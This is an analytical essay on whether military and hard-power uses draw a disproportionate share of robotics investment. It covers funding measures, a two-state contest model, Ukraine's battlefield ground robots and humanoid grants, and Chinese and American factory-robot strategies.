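# Why Military and Hard-Power Uses May Draw a Disproportionate Share of Robotics Investment

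## Robots, hard power and the meaning of a disproportionate share

Robotics is the branch of engineering that builds machines able to sense their surroundings and act on them physically. Armies, manufacturers, warehouses, hospitals, farms and households all buy such machines for different purposes. One hypothesis is that military and hard-power uses will draw a disproportionate share of robotics investment. Because states compete with one another, they may pay more for a robot that fights, or one that builds the means to fight, than ordinary markets pay for a robot that cleans floors or picks fruit. If so, engineers may solve the problems that matter for hard power first, and robots may be able to fight and manufacture long before they can nurse or build houses.

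How much that order matters depends on how far progress in one kind of robot carries over to the others. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, lists this as an open question in its research note on robotics, since nobody has yet shown how much an advance in military drones helps self-driving cars, industrial robots or humanoids.

### Robots, hard power and dual use

A robot, in the broad sense, is any machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, whether a person steers it remotely, shares control with software or leaves it to run alone. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) uses a similar definition, which includes drones, self-driving cars, factory manipulators and surgical instruments that a doctor operates remotely. The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) more narrowly defines a robot as a "programmed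 actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", where autonomy means the ability to carry out a task from sensing and without human intervention. Under that definition, an arm that a person works by remote control is only a "robotic device". On a strict reading, a drone that a soldier pilots by radio throughout its flight would not be a robot either, so a count of robots using this definition would miss a large class of weapons.

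Hard power is the ability to coerce others, or to resist their coercion, by force. It includes ships and shells as well as the industrial capacity to produce them, such as shipyards and shell factories. Most robot technology is dual-use to some degree, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a robot arm that welds car bodies can also weld armoured vehicles.

These definitions split the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that armies want robots that fight or support fighting, by carrying ammunition, clearing mines or watching the enemy. The second is that states want robots that manufacture, because a country that can make things quickly can arm itself quickly. Evidence for one claim does little to support the other. A contract for attack drones doesn't show why states want factory robots, and a subsidy for factory robots may have no military purpose. China's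 Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 is consistent with the manufacturing claim but doesn't prove it. The plan makes robotics central to the country's industrial system, but the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) describes the aim as economic growth.

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, publishes the most widely used counts of robots. According to its *World Robotics*, those counts exclude military robots, self-driving passenger vehicles and nearly all drones, and cover dual-use technology only in its civilian applications. No single series therefore gives a military share of robot spending, and anyone who wants one has to piece it together from budgets, company accounts and market estimates.

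### Kinds of money

Those sources mix at least five kinds of money.

| Kind of money | Who pays | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Defence research | Governments | Research, development and testing of military equipment |
| Procurement | Governments | Finished machines |
| Company research | Firms | Designs and software that the firm hopes to sell |
| Venture capital | Investment funds | A stake in a young company |
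| Factory purchases | Manufacturers | Robots that make other goods |

Adding venture funding, research spending and military sales together can count the same dollar twice. If a company raises $100 million from a venture fund, spends $60 million of it on research and sells $50 million of drones to an army, the three figures add up to $210 million, though only $150 million entered the company. Defence research spending overlaps with company research spending in a similar way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), private industry performs some of the research that the Pentagon funds.

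The kinds of funding also differ in what they can show about robots' abilities. Research money mostly funds work on tasks that machines cannot yet do, or cannot do reliably. Procurement and factory purchases mostly pay for more copies of machines that already work. For example, the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) puts the market value of industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. Venture investors bet on later sales, which may be to armies or warehouses, or may never happen.

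Figures for public investment can also mislead, because governments announce far more than they have spent. In the United States, the president's budget is a request, and only Congress can turn it into an appropriation, a law that gives agencies the authority to spend. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the appropriations process, House and Senate subcommittees hold hearings on the request and draft their own bills, both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president must sign it. If this process is not finished by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts, Congress may pass a continuing resolution, which keeps money flowing at a fixed rate, often the previous year's, and so does little to fund a new drone programme.

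A budget request can also be split into parts. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* lists $142.0 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation in one column and another $37.1 billion in a second. A news report could therefore accurately give the request as either $142 billion or $179 billion.

Even appropriated money is not paid out immediately. Officials must first divide it into portions, often by quarter, and agencies have limited authority to move it to other purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Executive Budget Process*. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute fact sheet, SIPRI (2026), found that Congress allocated $127 billion to the Defense Department for support related to Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, of which the department had paid out $65.1 billion, or about half, by the end of 2025. Comparing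 a drone budget request with a company's actual sales will therefore tend to overstate military spending.

### Three yardsticks for "disproportionate"

A share is disproportionate only by comparison with some other share, and the choice of comparison can decide the answer.

The simplest yardstick is output. It divides the military share of robot spending by the military share of everything the economy produces:

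ratio = (military share of robot spending) ÷ (military share of output)

If military spending were 2.5% of output and armies accounted for 20% of all spending on robots, the military's share of robot spending would be eight times its share of output (20 ÷ 2.5 = 8). The 20% is invented for illustration, but the 2.5% matches the latest real figure. SIPRI put world military spending at $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5% of world output, up from 2.4% in 2024.

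Even with a ratio of 8, civilians in this example buy four-fifths of the robots. Armies also buy a lot of machinery, while total output includes rent, haircuts and schooling, so the ratio is likely to be somewhat above 1 for almost any advanced machine. A higher ratio for robots than for trucks or computers would be more informative. The ratio also depends on how much of its output a country spends on its military. In Ukraine, where military spending reached an estimated 40% of output in 2025, the same hypothetical 20% share would give a ratio of 0.5, wrongly suggesting that the country neglects drones when it is relying on them to fight for its survival.

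The manufacturing claim makes the share even harder to calculate. If factories account for another 50% of robot spending in the invented economy, and all of it counts as hard power, the share rises to 70% and the ratio to 28. But a definition that includes every robot arm that welds a family car makes the claim meaningless. A sensible count would include only the capacity that a state pays for or protects for strategic reasons, which is difficult to identify because accounts rarely record those reasons.

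Research spending is a better yardstick for judging which abilities robots gain first. The comparison is then between the military share of robotics research and the military share of all research. Because armies fund a good deal of research in general, a disproportionate share is harder to show this way. If armies paid for 10% of all research and 20% of robotics research, the ratio would be 2, compared with 8 under the output yardstick.

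The ratio depends on what counts as research. For fiscal 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives $143.7 billion as the Pentagon's total for research, development, test and evaluation, of which $141.2 billion came through the main research title of the defence budget. Only about $89 billion of the money in those accounts meets the statistical definition of research and development, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation*. If non-military research totalled a hypothetical $800 billion, the military share of all research would be 15% on the broad definition and 10% on the narrow one. A 20% military share of robotics research would then give a ratio of 1.3 on the broad definition and 2 on the narrow one. Both shares in the ratio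 must use the same definition.

The remaining test is whether money spent on military robots does as much good as it would elsewhere. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes some alternatives. An estimated 30% of necessary surgery worldwide goes undone, and robots could automate parts of routine operations or let surgeons work remotely. The United States is short of workers in elder care and housebuilding, and world food production needs to rise by half by 2050. In an October 2026 paper, SIPRI researchers made similar comparisons for military budgets as a whole, setting them against falling development aid.

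Most people probably have this yardstick in mind when they call a share excessive, and it is also the hardest to apply. It requires comparing the benefits of the next dollar in each use, rather than the average benefits, and deterrence has no market price. A robot army's benefit is enormous if it prevents a war, but if it only cancels out a rival's, both countries have paid and neither is safer. Military robotics could therefore receive too little investment even at eight times the military's share of the economy, and the spending could be wasteful even if it exactly matched that share.

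### What today's robots do well and badly

Industrial robots are the most mature type. They are programmable arms that weld, lift, sort and assemble in workspaces that engineers have arranged around them. Factories had 5 million of them in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. These arms are fast and exact as long as parts arrive in the programmed positions. They are much worse at handling objects that vary, such as meat that needs carving.

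Drones (uncrewed aircraft or vessels) avoid one of the hardest problems in robotics because they do not have to grasp anything. They can watch, carry and strike, often at low cost. SIPRI notes that Russia's use of them has grown rapidly and has partly made up for its losses of costlier aircraft and armoured vehicles. Their weak point in war is the link to the operator, which an enemy can jam. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes two remedies: giving the drone enough autonomy to navigate or recognise a target without the link, or running the link through a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone as it flies.

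Ground robots, which are uncrewed land vehicles and walking machines, deliver ammunition and water under fire, evacuate the wounded and clear mines. Some are armed with guns or grenade launchers. They are also vulnerable to jamming. In civilian use, walking machines such as Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot inspect industrial sites for gas leaks.

Wheeled robots that move goods have found a large civilian market. Makers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, of which 117,500 were for transport and logistics, according to the federation's figures in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). They do best in warehouses and other places with predictable traffic. Public roads are harder for delivery robots, which face much the same problems there as self-driving cars.

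Humanoids are shaped roughly like people so that they can work in places and with tools designed for people. They attract the most attention of any robots but do the least work. Makers sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids in 2025, roughly one for every 85 industrial robots that factories installed, and LiveNews.co.nz reports that most applications are specialised and often need a human operator. Average prices were as high as $200,000 in 2024, battery life is short, and a simpler machine is usually better for repetitive assembly or moving materials. Investors have noticed these limits. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reported in September that Boston Dynamics had shelved a stock listing and that Chinese regulators were slowing a rush of listings by humanoid companies.

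The more general robots are held back largely by poor manipulation (grasping, moving and assembling objects), which stems largely from a shortage of data. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, or fragments of text. The largest robot datasets contain about a million episodes, each a record of what one robot saw and did during one task. Simulated data is cheaper than real data, but simulations often fail to reproduce the disorder of real places. Coefficient Giving, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that the largest manipulation models use only about 1% of the computing power that goes into leading AI models in other fields, which suggests that data limits them more than computing power does. Real episodes cost money to collect, so the data available depends on which tasks buyers pay to record, such as flying or folding laundry.

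### Four views

There are four main views of where investment in robots will go and what effect it will have. The first is that armies will be the strongest buyers, because a state that fears defeat will pay prices that no business could justify. The second is that automated factories are themselves hard power, so states will pay for manufacturing robots even if those robots never go near a battlefield. The third is that civilian markets will lead, because they are far larger than any army's budget and armies can adapt civilian products. The fourth is that military money diverts scarce engineers from civilian work that would have done more good.

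## The case that armies will pay most for robots

The view that armies will be the strongest buyers starts from how differently states and businesses value robots. A warehouse owner compares a robot's price with the wages it saves, and stops buying when the next one would not pay for itself. A defence ministry must also consider what its rival owns and what its country would lose if defeated.

Several proponents of this view would profit if it were true. ABI Research's *Defense Demand Reshapes Near-Term Robotics Market* describes defence as the largest and most immediate growth sector for robotics. ABI, which sells market research, argues partly from weak civilian demand. Companies deployed only about 1.5 million commercial robots in 2025 because uncertain supply chains and unstable economies made managers reluctant to buy equipment. Governments, by contrast, keep paying for defence whoever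 is in office. ABI expects Western suppliers to ship millions of defence drones in the coming years. Comparing those two numbers exaggerates the military side, since a drone that flies once counts as much as a factory arm that works for a decade. Defence spending is also less steady than ABI suggests; many countries cut it sharply after the Cold War.

Venture capital firms that share the view, such as Bessemer Venture Partners, have a financial interest in it too, because they make money when the start-ups they back find large customers. Foundation Future Industries, an American company that builds humanoids for military use, also has a financial interest. Its forecast that humanoids may become weapons by 2027 appears in Euronews' *When will humanoid robots go to war?* (2026).

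### Why a state might outbid a business

If an army buys 10,000 attack drones, the country next door becomes less safe and has a reason to buy drones or jammers of its own. A bakery that buys a better oven does no such harm to a bakery in another country. Ukraine's state defence-innovation cluster, Brave1, used similar reasoning when it announced a grant competition for military humanoids in July 2026. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots*, its head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, pointed to how fast China and the United States were developing such machines. Neither country is fighting Ukraine, so even a distant state's progress can create demand.

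A robot that keeps a soldier out of danger is also worth more than the soldier's wage. By mid-2026 Ukraine's forces had received 1,028 ground robots through one online marketplace for $11.7 million, or about $11,400 each. Suppose that such a robot makes ten supply runs before the enemy destroys it, so that each run costs $1,140. If a soldier would face a one in 100 chance of death or serious injury on the same run, the army would pay $114,000 for each casualty avoided, which most governments would consider cheap. A warehouse that paid $1,140 per trip to save an hour's work at $20 would lose $1,120 each time. The ten runs and the one in 100 risk are invented, but the gap is so large that other plausible numbers would lead to the same conclusion.

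Ground robots may not save Ukraine's army any labour. Euromaidan Press reports that each mission still needs a large team to manage it, though the team can work kilometres from the fighting. A business would rarely buy a machine that needed more people than the job it replaced. But moving people out of danger is enough reason for Ukraine to buy one, since one analyst estimated that the country was short of 100,000 trained infantry.

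States will also pay for machines that do not yet work well, because waiting could lose them a war. Brave1's grants cover every stage from testing a concept to finishing a product, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects*. In the United States, Foundation Future Industries has won $24 million in government contracts to test robots in logistics, inspection and weapons handling. Yet its Phantom humanoid carries only about 20 kilograms and has poor protection against water, according to Babel's *CNBC: Startup linked to Trumpʼs son tests humanoid combat robots in Ukraine*.

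However, a country at war may speed up work on robots that are almost ready while neglecting those that need another ten years. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, now runs a project to replace infantry with robots. He told Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots*, that he had no time for research and development and would begin with companies whose weapons had already passed tests.

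Finally, armies tolerate failure rates that would ruin a civilian product. Ukraine's 5th Assault Brigade lost some of its ground robots on their first sortie, while others completed dozens of missions each, according to razomua.media. No hospital could use a surgical robot with that record, but the brigade could use its robots because the alternative was to send people down the same road. This tolerance lets manufacturers sell early versions and learn from how they fail, although it presumably doesn't extend to robots that fire on their own side.

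### A two-state contest

A simple model shows how rivalry alone can sustain demand. Two states, A and B, compete for a prize worth V, such as a disputed territory. Each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined spending on robots. If A spends a and B spends b, then:

A's expected gain = V × a ÷ (a + b) − a

A should keep spending until its last dollar adds one dollar to its expected prize, which happens when V × b ÷ (a + b)² = 1. B faces the same condition with a and b swapped. Both conditions hold only when a = b = V/4. For a prize of $100 billion, each state spends $25 billion and has an even chance of winning. They would have the same odds if each spent one dollar. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

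If both states pay the same price for robots, that price does not affect how much they spend. At $25,000 per robot, $25 billion buys each side a million. If the price halves, each side still spends $25 billion and gets two million robots, but neither is safer.

The result changes if only A learns to build robots at half the price:

| Price of a robot | Spending by each state | Robots bought | A's chance of winning | A's expected gain |
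|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 for both | $25 billion | 1 million each | 50% | $25 billion |
| $12,500 for both | $25 billion | 2 million each | 50% | $25 billion |
| $12,500 for A, $25,000 for B | $22.2 billion | A 1.78 million, B 0.89 million | 67% | $44.4 billion |

Being the only state with the cheaper robot is worth an extra $19.4 billion to A, so A would be willing to spend up to that much on research to get it. Once B copies the design, the advantage disappears. This gives states a reason to fund machines before any business would, and to keep the results secret.

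In the model, a rival's purchases raise one's own demand only up to a point. If B spends b, A's best reply is to spend √(V × b) − b. When B raises its spending from $4 billion to $16 billion, A's best reply rises from $16 billion to $24 billion. But when B goes from $25 billion to $64 billion, A's best reply falls from $25 billion to $16 billion, because victory has become too unlikely to justify spending as much. Weak states may therefore drop out of a race, unless they are fighting for survival and the prize is worth far more to them.

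The model leaves out other weapons, budget limits, allies and the possibility of a settlement, all of which matter in real contests. Militaries fund robots from the same budgets as ships, shells and soldiers, so robot spending can rise even when total military spending doesn't. According to ABI, for example, the British government has begun to move investment from traditional warships to aerial and undersea drones under a £14 billion equipment plan, and has cut back proposals for more destroyers. The outcome may also depend more sharply on spending than the model assumes. If each state's chances depended on the square of its spending, each would spend V/2, and together they would spend the full value of the prize.

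The model also leaves out civilian buyers, who may spend more too as prices fall. Suppose the two states spend a total of $50 billion on robots and civilians spend another $50 billion, so the military share is half. Then the price halves, and the states still spend $50 billion. If civilians buy three times as many robots, they spend $75 billion and the military share drops to 40%. If they buy only 50% more, they spend $37.5 billion and the military share rises to 57%. Rivalry can explain why military spending doesn't fall as robots get cheaper, but not whether the military share will grow.

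### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine is the main test, because its army is short of infantry, faces a larger enemy and has bought ground robots in large numbers. The immediate reason for buying them was the spread of Russian first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) reports that these drones have effectively stopped ordinary vehicles from making supply runs, rotating troops and carrying out evacuations near the front. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a ground-robot company or battalion.

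Ukrainian forces completed 203,019 logistics and evacuation missions with ground robots between January and November 2026, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The monthly count rose from below 3,000 in November 2025 to 7,511 in January 2026, 14,059 in May, 25,136 in August and 31,769 in November. Growth has slowed, with November's count only about 1% above October's.

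These counts come from Delta, the army's battlefield software, where units log each successful mission and earn points to spend on equipment in Brave1's marketplace. Brave1's specialists verify the results, but units still have an incentive to record as many missions as they can. Because failed missions earn nothing, the totals also don't show how often robots fail to arrive.

Most missions deliver ammunition, food and water. The National Guard's robots alone have moved almost 6,200 tonnes of cargo, evacuated 499 service members and placed 143,000 mines and other obstacles in 2026, according to h.ua's *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (2026). A battalion commander in the Third Army Corps, which is one of the heaviest users of robots, said they handle about 80% of the corps's frontline logistics, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About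 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Robots also scout, clear mines and launch drones.

Fighting is a much smaller part of their work. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes one robot with a machine gun that reportedly held a position for about 45 days, and another that carried 12 anti-tank mines into an attack on Russian troops sheltering in a building. In January, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground robot near Lyman, in the Donetsk region. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots*, President Zelensky's office announced on 13 April that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, without losses. The article also reports a similar operation by another unit.

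Larger attacks are harder. In early November, Russian Telegram channels reported that 28 armed ground robots had attacked near Lyman, and claimed that their side had repelled them. According to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, two of the robots carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried a pair of anti-tank launchers each and eight were rolling bombs. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, agrees that Russian drones defeated the attack, but thinks the defeat will matter little because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. At the marketplace's average price, 28 robots would cost about $320,000 without weapons. An army can recover from that loss and try again far more easily than it could after losing 28 crews.

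Ukraine publishes more about Russian losses than about its own. It says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff's separate tally since 2022 stood at only 3,213 on 23 November (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Some of the difference may come from robots that survived a hit. Even the lower tally has risen by about 1,900 since May, when the General Staff started the count at 1,306, according to Euromaidan Press. If that tally is roughly right, Russia has been losing about ten ground robots a day and must keep buying replacements to maintain its fleet.

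The war in Ukraine supports much of the argument about why armies buy robots. Ukraine adopted ground robots within about two years, uses them despite heavy losses and values them mainly for keeping people alive. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, projects that units which use them actively could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. These figures are projections, not measured reductions.

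An army can want ground robots badly and still be a small customer, because the robots it wants are cheap. Ukraine's Defence Ministry was contracting 25,000 ground robots in 2026. At $11,400 each, they would cost about $285 million, less than 2% of the $16.7 billion that the International Federation of Robotics gives for the world market in industrial robot installations. Aerial drones would add a great deal to the military total.

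### Humanoid grants and the Army of Robots

Humanoids are a better test of whether states will fund robots that are far from ready. Euromaidan Press describes Ukraine as the first state to fund combat humanoids as a separate category. According to Libertad Digital's *Ucrania lanza un programa para desarrollar robots humanoides* (2026), Brave1 wants them to carry ammunition and supplies, evacuate the wounded and scout. It expects the first models to be simple and to demonstrate particular abilities.

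Current machines are far from able to do this work. Foundation delivered its Phantom MK-1 to Ukraine for evaluation in March. Humanoids of this kind are expensive and heavy, have short battery life, and often have trouble balancing, according to Gwara Media's *Ukraine to hold grant competition for developing humanoid robots for Ukrainian military*.

The grants are also small. The ministry has promised more than UAH 100 million, about $2.4 million, for competitions in which humanoids share the money with aerial buggies, laser air defence, radars and defences against glide bombs. Brave1 had paid out $50 million in grants by June 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new grant list reads like map of war*, so the new money is about 5% of that sum. The largest ordinary Brave1 grant, UAH 8 million or about $190,000, is slightly less than one humanoid cost at the highest average prices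 of 2024. Ukraine is willing to explore humanoids but is not yet paying a premium for them.

In September 2026 Fedorov announced the Army of Robots, a project to bring engineers, start-ups and investors together to build walking and other ground robots that could eventually replace infantry. He modelled it on the Army of Drones, which he started in 2022 as minister for digital transformation and which opened the military market to Ukrainian drone makers. He wants Ukraine to build these ground robots before Russia, whose larger army and industry can scale up new weapons quickly.

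He set a six-month deadline, about late March 2027, for a confirmed battlefield result from a "humanoid-like" robot, and a one-year deadline, about late September 2027, for an assault in which robots do the most dangerous parts with no infantry beside them. He also said a prototype could be ready in a month, according to Есина (2026), *На Украине собрались строить роботов для замены пехоты*, an article in the Russian state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that draws on his interview with Forbes Ukraine. The robot's first jobs might be launching drones, reloading a machine gun or changing the batteries in remote sensors. Ground robots already launch drones, but reloading a gun or changing a battery takes manipulation, which is much harder for a machine.

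There appears to have been no public report of a prototype or battlefield result by early December. The project's target for an assault is also loose. Ukrainian forces had already taken a position without infantry in April, five months before Fedorov announced the project, and the failed attack near Lyman would have met most of the description. A more demanding test would be whether robots can repeatedly take and hold ground against an enemy with plenty of drones. A former minister who is looking for partners runs the project, so it is better evidence of what he hopes the army will want than of what the army has agreed to buy.

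### Slow purchases, cheap wheels and arms control

Ukraine buys weapons unusually quickly. Its Defence Ministry approved 67 new models of ground robot for military use in the first half of 2026, and units can order equipment directly with the points they earn. Suppliers elsewhere face a longer process. ABI advises robot makers to obtain security accreditation, trace their supply chains and remove Chinese components before they try to sell to Western armies. In the United States, a continuing resolution can also delay money that the Pentagon has requested for a new programme. The US Army chose five winners in a humanoid robot competition in 2026 (Militarnyi, *U.S. Army Selects Five Winners in Humanoid Robot Competition*, 2026), but a prize does not commit it to buying any robots. Such delays may make a state a poor customer for a start-up that runs out of cash in 18 months, even if the state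 values its robot highly.

Armies also tend to prefer cheap machines. None of the 67 newly approved models walks on two legs, and the robots that succeed at the front have wheels, tracks or four legs, because these designs are simpler and quicker to replace. Fedorov expects his humanoid to cost $40,000 to $70,000 at first and $10,000 to $20,000 in mass production. At the initial price, $1 million would buy 14 to 25 humanoids, or about 88 ground robots at the marketplace's average price. Mud and shell craters also make it hard for humanoids to balance, and hills, trees and buildings block radio signals to any ground robot far more often than to a drone.

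An army that expects to lose its robots has good reason to keep each one simple, which weakens the argument that armies will pay the highest prices. Tolerance for failure creates a market for crude machines, but it also reduces demand for sophisticated ones. Hospitals and factories, which keep a robot for years, can justify a much higher price for each machine. Armies may be willing to spend more in total, but not necessarily on the most capable robots.

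International rules could also reduce demand, though probably not soon. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to write the text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

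In the contest model, an agreement to spend less would benefit both states but would be fragile. With a prize of $100 billion, a treaty that cut each state's spending from $25 billion to $12.5 billion would save each $12.5 billion and leave the odds unchanged. But either state could then gain about $4 billion by secretly raising its spending to $23 billion, so each would want a way to inspect the other.

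Rules on autonomy might also not affect most of today's ground robots, because people operate them remotely. The rules would have more effect on robots that can keep fighting after the enemy jams their link to the operator, and jamming gives both armies a strong reason to want such robots.

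## The case that automated factories are hard power

Automated factories can be seen as hard power because an army that loses robots every day depends on the factories that replace them. But companies already buy factory robots to cut costs, so anyone who holds this view has to explain why a state would want more of them than companies would buy on their own.

### What makes a factory robot strategic

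Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a general test for which goods deserve attention from the top of government:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is a good's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. It leads companies and individual military services, left to themselves, to buy too much or too little. Nationalisation here means the degree to which that cost or benefit falls on one country and not on its rivals; it doesn't refer to state ownership. The three factors are multiplied, so a score near zero on any of them makes the product small. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but Ding and Dafoe don't count it as strategic because most countries can easily build or buy one. Basic medical research benefits many people who never pay for it,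 but it scores low on nationalisation because rivals share those benefits.

Ding and Dafoe describe three ways such externalities arise. Under the cumulative logic, experience and scale raise barriers against latecomers, as with aircraft engines. Under the infrastructure logic, a technology's benefits spread through the economy, far beyond the firm that pays for it, as those of railways did in the United States between 1850 and 1890. Under the dependency logic, an enemy could cut off a supply that has few substitutes. In the First World War, Britain's blockade stopped Germany from importing Chilean nitrates, which it used to make explosives. Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply.

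Factory robots fit the infrastructure logic best. When a car maker decides whether to install a robot, it counts what it would save on cars. The country would also gain more technicians who can program robots, and a plant that could make armoured vehicles in a war. The car maker doesn't count those gains, so it may automate less than its government would like. They stay mostly inside the country because the plant and its staff do. A rival can acquire the robots more easily, since several countries export them. The working factory is therefore more of a strategic asset than the robot's design.

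The claim that a lead in robotics compounds is more contested. Casado and Neuberger (2025), in *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, argue that a country with more robots in use collects more data, trains better robots and therefore deploys even more. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that could profit from the lighter regulation they recommend. Their argument is weaker for the robots that factories already own. An arm that repeats one programmed weld produces little data that would help a robot handle unfamiliar objects. Cheung (2025), in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, says most of China's industrial robots do basic manufacturing tasks with little AI. Know-how is probably a firmer source of advantage. Toolmakers, robot assemblers and customers work close together in Shenzhen and Shanghai, and Casado and Neuberger expect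 them to learn to make parts that Western firms cannot copy at any price.

The argument about dependency applies to a few precision components. A harmonic reducer is a compact gear that turns a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. Cheung, a China specialist at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that one Japanese company, Harmonic Drive Systems, has held 80% of the international market. In 2022, Japanese and European firms had about 90% of China's market for planetary roller screws, which drive the arms and thighs of humanoid robots. China is catching up in reducers. In February 2025, Cheung put the domestic market share of Green Harmonic, a company in Suzhou, at about 26%. That September, Casado and Neuberger put it above 30%, with prices 30% to 50% below those of foreign rivals.

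The United States is vulnerable too, because the neodymium magnets in high-performance motors come mainly from China. But cutting off magnets or reducers would take effect more slowly than cutting off oil, because existing robots would keep working until they wore out. Such an embargo would do the most harm to a country trying to expand its factories quickly.

Ding and Dafoe's test covers what governments should treat as strategic, and governments often get this wrong. In 1986 the US government, worried about its defence industry, designated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated five-year limits on exports from Japan and other countries. Many of those tools were standard models that no single country dominated. The limits also held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, which had begun to reduce American dependence on Japan. Ding and Dafoe think officials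 should have concentrated on the few types that Japan did dominate, such as machines for grinding ceramics. A government could make the same mistake with robots and spend a disproportionate amount on them without becoming much more powerful.

### China's robot plans

China is the main example of a state that treats factory robots as a national priority. Its factories use about 2 million industrial robots, around 4.5 times as many as Japan's, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Made in China 2025, the government's 2015 industrial strategy, listed robotics among ten priority sectors and called for breakthroughs in reducers, motors, sensors and controllers. Officials began to discuss the strategy less openly after the United States and other Western countries complained, but Cheung finds that later plans kept its aims.

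The most detailed of these is the 14th Five-Year Plan for the robot industry, which the government issued in December 2021. It set a target of doubling the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers by 2025, from 246 in 2020, when China already had nearly twice the world average. It also called for the industry's revenue to grow by more than 20% a year, for key components to match foreign ones in performance and reliability, and for three to five clusters of robot companies to gain international influence. The plan's goal for 2035 was for the industry as a whole to lead the world.

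Parts of the plan suggest a concern with power. It describes robotics as a frontier where the main industrial countries are competing, and it calls for more stable supply chains and for coordination between development and security. The 15 bodies that issued it include the agency responsible for defence science and industry, according to a Japanese translation by the Beijing office of NEDO, a Japanese government technology agency. Cheung adds that special-purpose robots, one of the three categories of robot in the 2015 strategy, include military applications.

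Yet most of the plan is civilian. It lists robots that prune fruit trees, clean fish nets, pour concrete, glaze bathroom ceramics and help elderly people wash. The plan presents robots as a way of coping with an ageing population, and the health and civil affairs ministries signed it alongside the defence agency. The defence agency's signature shows that it is interested in the industry, but not that military needs determined the targets.

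Later plans have a similar mixture of aims. In January 2023, 17 government departments issued a "robotics+" plan that repeated the target for robot density and chose ten areas of application, according to Xinhua's *China to boost density of manufacturing robots* (2023). In November 2023, a guideline on humanoid robots called for two or three companies with global influence by 2025 and a "secure and reliable" supply chain by 2027, according to Xinhua's *China aims to build innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025* (2023). The government's January 2026 policy on AI in manufacturing, translated by Georgetown University's research centre CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, aims for two or three globally influential companies and 1,000 model enterprises for others to follow.

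China's national plan for 2026 to 2030 comes closest to framing the goal as rivalry. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, China's leaders aim to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition" and to pursue development and security together. But these aims cover the whole economy, including grain and housing, and have little to do with robots in particular.

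*Ten-Year Achievements and Future Prospects* (2026), a review of China's machine-tool and robot industries by Chinese engineers Chen, Wang, Li and colleagues, places the country at the front of the world's second tier. It recommends exceptional measures to bring China's robots into the leading group by 2035.

### American arguments for a response

Several American writers describe factory robots as a source of national power more directly than the Chinese plans do. In *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, Anoosh Kumar, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls robotics the "operating system" of industrial power. Kumar has no obvious commercial interest, but the article is a short opinion piece arguing for a national robotics strategy.

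Its most useful evidence compares robot purchases with wages. Robots save more money where workers cost more, so high-wage countries should buy more of them. The United States installs only about two-thirds of the robots expected from its labour costs, while China installs more than twelve times the number expected from its own. Kumar concludes that China treats robotics as strategy. The gap does suggest that something besides wage savings drives Chinese purchases, but that need not be the state. Casado and Neuberger think a focus on subsidies leaves out most of the explanation. They credit fierce competition, dense supply chains and the huge variety of Chinese factories, and they note that China supports electric vehicles and batteries more heavily than robots.

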